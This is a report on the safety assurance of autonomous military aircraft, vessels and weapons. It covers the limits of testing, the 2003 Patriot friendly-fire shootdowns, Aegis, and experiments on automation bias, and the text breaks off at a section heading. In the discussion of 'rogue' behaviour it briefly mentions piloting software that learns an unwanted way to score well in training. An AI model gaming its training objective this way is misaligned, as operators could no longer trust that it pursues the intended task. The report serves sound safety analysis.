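# Safety risks of autonomous military aircraft and vessels: missing assurance, unexpected behaviour and over-reliance

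## What autonomous military systems are and how they are shown to be safe

Autonomous military systems are aircraft, missiles, boats and ground vehicles that carry out some part of their task without a person directing each action. The term also covers standalone software, such as a program that ranks possible targets for an officer. Armed forces want these systems because a machine can go where no commander would send a crew and stay there for weeks, and because one operator may be able to supervise several at once. Like all machines, they fail, and some fail in ways their operators find hard to foresee or even to notice in time.

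Safety here means protecting a force's own people, bystanders and the machine from accidental harm. A missile hitting a friendly aircraft is a safety failure, but harm to its intended target is not. Whether anyone should let a machine decide to kill is a separate dispute with its own literature.

### From remote control to learned behaviour

A pilot in a ground station flies the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, by remote control, using a stick whose commands reach the aircraft over a satellite link. The Reaper also uses automation, which means that machinery carries out fixed steps written in advance. Its autopilot holds height and heading, and if the link drops, the aircraft flies a route that the crew loaded beforehand. Nobody steers the aircraft while the link is down, but it makes no choices of its own, and anyone with the flight plan could work out where it will go.

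An autonomous system here means a machine that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. One example is Sea Hunter, a 40-metre vessel that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 2016 to make long voyages with nobody aboard. People give it a destination, and it has to find its own way among other ships while obeying the collision regulations, which set who gives way to whom. Nobody can plan its exact course in advance, because the course depends on what the other ships do.

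The border of autonomy is not sharp, and definitions differ. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reserves "autonomy" for systems that use AI to decide their own course of action. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition, the capacity to achieve goals independently of external control, which does not mention AI. The wider definition is more useful for thinking about accidents, because hand-written collision-avoidance rules can also steer a boat somewhere its owners did not expect.

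A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from hand-written rules. A typical example is a neural network, a large array of adjustable numbers, that labels objects in a ship's camera images as "buoy" or "trawler" after training on many thousands of labelled pictures. A boat can be autonomous while running entirely on hand-written rules, and a drone under full remote control can use a learned component to label images for its pilot. The distinction between learning and autonomy matters because the usual process for clearing military equipment for use works tolerably well for automation but much less well for learning.

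### How a conventional aircraft or ship gets its clearance

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard shared by all the US military services, describes the method as a cycle. Engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, find ways to reduce it, check that the risk has actually fallen, and have someone with the proper authority accept the risk that remains. The standard covers hardware and software from design through disposal, and the same steps apply to ships and aircraft.

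The US Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017), a bulletin for engineers who apply the airworthiness standard to aircraft, gives a simple example. A programme office modifies an aircraft but has no evidence that the new wiring stays clear of the hydraulic lines, as an airworthiness criterion requires. The missing evidence points to a hazard, wiring too close to hydraulic lines, which could lead to a mishap, an uncontrolled fire.

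The engineers then grade the mishap by severity and probability. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, which covers any death or a loss of $10 million or more. Probability runs from frequent (at least one in a thousand per flight hour) to improbable (less than one in a million). There is also a grade for hazards that the designers have removed. Together, the severity and probability grades determine how senior the person who signs for the risk must be, and nobody may authorise flight until someone has accepted every risk on the list.

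The risk of losing an aircraft to a fault also depends on how many hours are flown. According to the bulletin, a fault that destroys one aircraft per 100,000 flight hours has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss during a 100-hour test programme. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year should expect to lose one aircraft to it annually.

For software, the process depends on written records that link each safety requirement to the code. For example, "Do not descend below a safe height" becomes a requirement on the altimeter, then on the routine that reads the altimeter, then on particular lines of code, and each of these has its own test. An inspector can trace any line back to the reason for it, or any hazard to the lines that guard against it.

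Assurance is evidence and argument that give justified confidence that a system will behave safely in its intended use. A safety case is a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Some of the evidence concerns how people built the system, and some concerns how the finished system performs. Dstl also wants safety cases to include negative evidence, which means engineers should try to make the system misbehave. If they find nothing wrong, they probably have not looked hard enough.

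A safety case covers a system only within its operating limits, which are the conditions (weather, traffic, speed, task) in which somebody has shown it to be safe. A boat with a safety case for daylight trials in sheltered water might also be safe in a crowded strait at night, but nobody has shown that it is.

### Where learned components break the chain

To build a network that labels pictures, developers collect labelled images, choose a measure of error, and run a training program that adjusts the network until the error is small. Nobody writes down what a trawler looks like, so any requirement is implicit in the images and in the error measure, called the loss function. Dstl acknowledges that training data capture the requirement only imprecisely. A carelessly chosen loss function treats every mistake as equally bad, even though mistaking a buoy for a trawler causes a detour and mistaking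 a trawler for open water may kill people. The finished network is a mass of numbers, and an inspector cannot trace any of them back to a hazard. When the network fails a test, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so the developers add data or change the training and try again.

Image-processing software is also hard to test because it has so many possible inputs. For an altimeter routine, engineers can list the readings that matter and test at the edges of the range. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Nearly all of these are meaningless noise, so Dstl sorts the possibilities into domains. The input domain is everything the software will accept. The operational domain is the part of it that the designers expect in use, including images from a broken camera and images an enemy has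 doctored. This sorting helps testers decide where to focus their effort, but it does not establish how much testing is enough.

Testers cannot safely assume that software will work in cases between those they have tried, whereas they can assume that a bridge able to carry fifty tonnes will carry forty. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that digital systems respond discontinuously and fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events. Learned components can also do well on familiar material and badly on material just outside it. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) cites a medical program that beat clinicians at classifying skin lesions when the images resembled its training data, but did significantly worse on images from elsewhere.

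Finally, retraining a network can change its response to any input, including inputs it handled correctly before, so earlier test results do not establish how the retrained network will behave. Dstl advises testing again after every change to the data, the algorithm or the computing hardware. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies much the same rule to self-driving cars. It says that trends across earlier versions may lend some confidence, but each software version needs its own road testing. Retesting after every change is awkward for an armed force at war, which will want to send out updates whenever the enemy changes its methods.

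Because the system has no written requirements and its possible inputs cannot all be listed, showing that it is safe depends more on trials of the complete system.

### What failure-free testing can prove

If a new drone has dangerous failures at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it flies n hours without one is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, which is about 3. Any rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%, so after n hours without a failure, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

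The US Air Force calls a mishap improbable once its rate falls below one per million hours. To show that a system meets this threshold, a manufacturer needs about 3 million hours without failure. Ten aircraft each flying 500 hours a year would take about 600 years to reach that total.

| Failure rate to rule out, per flight hour | US Air Force grade just below that rate | Who accepts a catastrophic risk of that grade | Failure-free hours needed | Time for ten aircraft at 500 hours a year each |
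|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Probable | The service's acquisition executive | 3,000 | About 7 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | Occasional | The service's acquisition executive | 30,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | Remote | A program executive officer | 300,000 | 60 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Improbable | The program manager | 3,000,000 | 600 years |

A single failure along the way makes things worse. The same claim then takes about 4.7 million hours, or some 950 years.

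*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means an aircraft that was not good enough would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the aircraft is good enough. To estimate that probability, an assessor must take the Bayesian approach of starting with a degree of belief and updating it on the test results. Even with this approach, Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without failure can claim only a 50% chance that the next t hours will also pass without failure.

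Reliability is even harder to demonstrate by testing in civil aviation, where airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that must fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that ten copies tested continuously would take about 114,000 years to produce one expected failure, and ten thousand copies would take 114 years. Military requirements are often lower, according to Littlewood and Strigini, because protection against the enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative design needed to protect against the system's own faults.

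The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate that these cars are safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their central figure, which comes from applying the 3/n rule to miles driven. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show that they match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

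All of these figures rest on assumptions that make the system look safer than it is. One is that the failure rate is constant. The US Air Force tells its engineers to assume this only when it is justified, as with bird strikes or lightning, and it seldom is for parts that wear out. Another is that test conditions represent real use. Zhao and colleagues treat a move to another country as enough to change a car's failure rate, and in war an opponent actively looks for conditions in which the machine fails.

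Test hours should also be independent of one another. Ten aircraft that run identical software over the same desert range in clear weather may be repeating one easy test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a long clean record is consistent with such repetition. A few early failures can help, because they show that the trials do not all have the same result.

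The calculation also assumes that nobody changes the software. Developers fix the faults they find, which makes the software more reliable, but at a falling rate. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system in which, between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The gains slow because the frequent faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to the damage that fault may do.

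Airliners nonetheless enter service after perhaps a thousand test flights. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this can be reasonable. A regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, not in the type's whole life of a hundred million flights or more. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. The initial confidence comes from the design work, and it has to be strong. Littlewood and Strigini found that an assessor who wants to claim a median of a million hours to failure after only a thousand hours of testing must more or less have believed it beforehand. The development record of conventional software gives some grounds for such a belief, but much of that record is missing for a learned component.

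Zhao and colleagues showed how an assessor can use partial prior knowledge, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure, by assuming the least favourable set of beliefs that fits it. They suggest getting this knowledge from a simple safety subsystem that has no learned parts, can be verified with conventional methods and brings the vehicle to a safe stop. A car can pull over and a boat can usually cut its engine, but an aircraft has to keep flying, which makes a "safe stop" harder to define. For aircraft, engineers turn to runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor takes control before the complex controller crosses a safety limit. Zhao and colleagues accept that even with such help, some reliability targets will stay out of practical reach.

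Ashmore (2014), of Dstl, is a little more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, which shows the limits of testing by itself. The arithmetic may be most useful for catching exaggerated claims. A December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends it on that ground, arguing that a claim is overoptimistic if it would fail even under the most favourable assumptions.

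### Three concerns, and how each feeds the others

The most direct concern is missing assurance, meaning that forces may put a system into use without good evidence that it is safe, partly because nobody has agreed what good evidence would look like. The US Department of Defense has called it imperative to develop system safety practice further as autonomy and AI come into use. When Abeywickrama and colleagues brought together six British regulatory and assurance bodies in 2024, the participants noted that a lack of established standards and benchmarks complicates the approval of autonomous robots. Those were civil robots that inspect railways and piers and do not face an enemy. The existing evidence also tends to cover only the machine. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 research projects on the safety of autonomous technology and found only one that had applied a method for studying the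 wider work setting of people, tasks and organisation.

The second concern is unexpected behaviour, which journalists often call "rogue". Here the word means any action by a system that its operators neither ordered nor expected, and it does not imply intent. The cause may be a cracked connector, an old command left in a queue, or piloting software that learned an unwanted way to score well in training. A drone that flies over the horizon because its satellite-navigation receiver has failed has gone rogue in this sense.

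Because the definition depends on what operators expect, a machine can go rogue while working exactly as its designers intended. This can happen through mode confusion, which is an operator's mistaken belief about which state a system is in or who has control of it. For example, the same autopilot dial might set an angle of descent in one mode and a speed of descent in another. A pilot who has the wrong mode in mind could enter a sensible number and make the aircraft dive. Testing the software would reveal no fault, so a safety case that considers only the software will miss the danger.

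The third risk is over-reliance, which can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it fails to report. For example, an operator may accept the label "hostile" for a radar track that is plainly following an airline route, or a sailor may stop looking out of the window because the collision alarm is quiet. Even careful people can do this, because the machine is usually right, checking it takes time, and in combat there may be very little time.

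These problems make each other worse. If nobody has tested a system's operating limits, the crew cannot know when the system is about to exceed them, so unexpected behaviour becomes more likely. That behaviour is more dangerous if the supervisor has stopped paying close attention. Designers often rely on the supervisor in the safety case. If they assume the supervisor will catch 99 of every 100 failures, but the supervisor catches only 50, fifty times as many failures get through as the safety case allowed for.

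Good performance makes the supervisor's job harder, because an operator who has watched a system run for 500 hours without trouble will naturally come to trust it. But by the 3/n rule, those 500 hours cannot rule out a rate of about one dangerous failure every 170 hours.

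## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck where two soldiers watch radar screens. The truck's computer classifies each object the radar detects as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. Programmers wrote the classification rules by hand, so Patriot is automated but has no machine-learned component. Several batteries report to one battalion headquarters.

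During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. It counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

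### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names the dead as the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

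The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings on what the battery's crew saw and did. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the track electronically, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

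The computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply identifying the aircraft as friendly. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles on sale or in service around the world, and a Tornado descending towards an airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

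The electronic query is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded answer. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder cannot answer, so a missing answer does not show that an aircraft is hostile. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code, Mode 4, was working that night, but the Tornado did not answer. The board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission, although ground staff had checked the transponder before engine start. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that triggers no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. A power failure might have prevented the Tornado from answering in either mode, but the board counted the missing codes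 as a contributory factor.

The battery's isolation may explain why it lacked the codes. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the machine was autonomous. Without a data link, the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

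The crew could also have waited, and the computer would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training focused more on generic threats than on spotting false alarms.

According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Another was the return route, which planners had drawn up without taking the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

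### The F-16

Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, citing a Central Command briefing, reported that a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 on 24 March, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. This meant that the radar was tracking the jet closely enough to guide a missile. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, suggested that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one.

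It is less clear than in the other two cases how the Patriot's computer had classified the jet and how long the pilot had to decide. *Air Defense* (2003), an item on the military-news website StrategyPage, reports that the battery's crew took cover from Iraqi mortars and left the radar and launchers on automatic. If so, nobody at the battery chose to track the F-16. But the report of mortars may be mistaken. A press account in the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who was with the battery, as saying that everyone there mistook the American missile for a mortar attack.

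Patriot radars had also alarmed other aircrews. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on pilots who had to manoeuvre hard, drop decoys and call radar control planes to get a Patriot to break its radar lock.

### The F/A-18

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that battery crews provided this by leaving the computer in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby. No missile could then launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

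On 2 April two Navy F/A-18 Hornets were returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. According to a reconstruction from Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), Echo Battery's screens showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery itself. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) adds, from Central Command's summary, that another battery had already reported a missile and that headquarters had agreed, and each report made the operators more confident in the others.

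Seconds before the predicted impact, the officer directing the battle at headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The standby setting, which commanders had added as a safeguard after the first accident, was all that had been holding the missiles back, and it made this mode confusion possible. Two missiles launched before the crew could open the display that would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or a plane. They destroyed one of the Hornets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

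The sources disagree about what the radar had detected. According to Central Command, operators at two batteries and headquarters mistook the Hornet for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference created a false missile track with no object on it, and that the interceptor, which steers itself with its own seeker at the end of its flight, found the Hornet nearby. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how such "ghost tracks" arose when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the agreement between batteries was poor evidence of a missile, because using several radars had caused the error. Investigators could not replay the engagement to find out, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

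False tracks had appeared before. Riggs was with the battalion in Kuwait before the invasion when he saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

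Some crews held their fire. On the night White died, the second Hornet also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than Echo and waited to examine the flight data. The next day, Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but its officers did not trust the display enough to do so.

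### Why most alarms can be false

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30 days of major combat, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. With so many flights, even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

If the computer detects every real missile and mistakes a fraction *p* of friendly flights for missiles, it will raise 9 true alarms and 41,000*p* false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is then 9 / (9 + 41,000*p*). The table applies this formula to several illustrative error rates, using the Board's numbers of flights and missiles.

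| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | True alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

If a computer mistook one in every 1,000 friendly flights for a missile, more than four in five of its missile alarms would be false. For 99% of its alarms to be real, it could make this mistake on no more than about one friendly flight in 450,000. The error rate for each radar observation would have to be lower still, because one flight may pass many batteries. About 60 batteries were in the field, so the Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

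The same arithmetic explains how a crew could learn to trust the machine in training. In an exercise with 100 incoming missiles and 100 friendly flights, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce an average of 0.1 false alarms, so 99.9% of alarms would be real. The computer is just as accurate as before, with only the mix of traffic changed. The Board made a similar point, judging that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for Iraq.

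Commanders expected chemical warheads, and a missile that got through could have killed far more people than were aboard any jet. Even an 18% chance that an alarm was real might therefore justify firing if there were no time to learn more. But because the alarm would probably be false, any quick check, such as looking at the target's speed, would be very valuable.

Patriots shot down about one in 20,000 friendly flights, but two of the eleven engagements by American batteries were against friendly aircraft. The record therefore looks good or bad depending on whether it is measured per flight or per engagement.

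### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had to act fast, and a high risk of error was acceptable because it would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where air traffic is dense and easier to misidentify. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use that mode.

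In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army was pleased with the results. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble if the Army kept relying on automatic mode. The Army nevertheless reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. By 2002, its official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

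In 2004 the head of the Army's air defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team replied that alertness was only part of the problem. His article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) sets out the team's two main findings. The first is that designers had automated every function they could and left operators to supervise the rest, without asking whether people could do that job. The second is that crews showed automation bias, which laboratory experiments also find. Hawley was reluctant to blame the crews, because they had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

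Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Taking the system out of automatic mode would therefore not have been enough to prevent all the incidents, because an operator who approves whatever the computer proposes does little more than add a short delay.

### The Navy's Aegis system and Iran Air 655

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. The two have much the same settings: operators can identify targets by hand, have the computer identify them for a person to engage, or let the computer fire unless somebody stops it. The services use the systems differently, however. In the Navy, several qualified people work on identifying a radar track, even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and training manuals warn that equipment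 such as IFF may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Navy's policies favoured human decisions, while the Army's favoured the machine's.

The Navy's approach had already failed on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. The crew decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Aegis correctly showed it climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

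Kahn and colleagues treat the shooting down of the airliner as the reverse of the Patriot accidents, in that people discounted a machine that was right. That may be too simple. Ding reports a reconstruction by a Navy officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway, in which Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received correct data about the American aircraft, which was descending. In that case, their mistake was to assume that the number still referred to the airliner. Another explanation is that they misread the airliner's decreasing distance as its altitude.

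The comparison is also weak because it rests on a small number of accidents, 15 years apart, with no count of how often each system correctly held its fire. The Navy's scepticism also had limits. The 1991 manual that warned of faulty IFF told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if it gave no correct reply and time was short. Under that rule, the Tornado would also have been treated as an enemy. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea, according to *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion*, a report in the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz. Service policy seems to affect how much operators defer to a machine, but the accidents do not show that the Navy's policy is safer.

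### Software procurement as a rival explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that contractors and procurement officials made many of the important decisions years before these accidents. In his view, accounts of the accidents start too late because they examine what crews did in the final minutes or how the services trained them. Military software usually follows a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much, so operators have to work around its faults.

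Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the Aegis contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators in combat had to work out the change in altitude in their heads, on paper or on a calculator. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Later, the threats used in sea tests were so predictable that crews could guess roughly when and from where the next one would come.

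Operational testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 IFF had also performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had made sure it was fixed. Ding argues that better crews could not have compensated for much of this, because they had so little time and information for overruling the computer.

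Ding argues persuasively that the faults had a long history, but he overstates his claim about crews. Alpha Battery's officers overruled the computer and saved the second Hornet, and the British board thought that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Procurement better explains why there were so many false tracks, while the difference between the battery that fired and the one that waited is better explained by operator trust. Both accounts also rely heavily on Hawley, who is the source for much of Ding's case about Patriot's development and who blamed designers and trainers as well as crews from the start.

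It is also hard to show that the waterfall sequence causes accidents. Ding describes it as the typical way of developing military software, so it would precede most accidents whether or not it caused them. To address this, he looks at a case where the Air Force worked differently. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, a team called Kessel Run used feedback from users to repair its flight-planning software within 12 hours. But this was one operation, and the software scheduled flights rather than fired missiles. Frequent updates also require frequent retesting, and Ding accepts that continuous updating may not suit systems with the highest stakes, such as nuclear command.

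### What changed, and whether it worked

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile hits. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the new rule was not tested in the war. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

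The Army then replaced standby with a setting called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but requires an operator to approve each engagement explicitly. Operators can now prepare to fire without also agreeing to fire, which they could not do when White was killed. The Army also added oversight to the approval chain for firing, and its instructors began teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications and practise on incidents like those of 2003. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

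These changes appear to have only partly worked. Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes of the 2003 kind still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. The Army had not lengthened training substantially and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. His team had demonstrated training built around repeated practice on hard cases. Units got some of the extra equipment but did not adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. An inexperienced operator can still press the consent button for a false track.

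Patriot's recent combat use also leaves the question open. In June 2025 two batteries fired the largest Patriot salvo in American history to defend Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History* reports that the batteries had about 44 soldiers, the oldest a 28-year-old captain. But aircraft had left the base beforehand, and during a heavy missile attack, a target that the system identifies as a missile probably is one.

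The loss of three American F-15s in crowded skies over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 was a closer parallel to 2003. Kuwaiti Patriot batteries were suspected at first, but later reports, including Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who had mistaken the jets for hostile aircraft. All six crew members survived.

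## How far people defer to AI advice on targets

After an accident, it is hard to tell how much a crew deferred to a computer and how much they lacked the time or information to disagree. In an experiment, researchers can choose when the machine's advice is wrong and count how often people follow it. Several teams have done this by asking volunteers to tell friend from enemy in pictures.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

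Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In some rounds there was no advice and the first answer stood. In the rest, an adviser gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

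People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The rate after AI advice varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their model predicts that the rate rises from 20% for people with the least background to a peak of 25% for people with some, then falls to 16% for people with the most. They see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

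However, a changed answer is not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than chance, and the adviser was right about half the time, so someone who was guessing would lose no accuracy on average by following the advice. The 23% therefore measures how much the advice influenced people, and many of those changes could have been sensible. Among people who had done badly during practice, changes after AI advice were correct about half the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most.

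### When following advice is justified

Researchers usually sort responses to AI advice into four kinds. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice are correct. Following wrong advice is called automation bias, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance, or "algorithm aversion". But an operator does not know at the time which advice is wrong, so even sensibly trusting a good adviser will sometimes lead to error.

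A fairer test compares the adviser's accuracy with the operator's. Suppose the operator is right with probability *p*, the adviser is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the adviser is

*r*(1 − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *r*)],

which is more than half whenever *r* is greater than *p*. An operator who is right 72% of the time should therefore defer to an adviser who is right 90% of the time, because the adviser will be right in 78% of their disagreements. The same operator should ignore an adviser that answers at random, because it will be right in only 28% of them.

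### A robot that gave random advice

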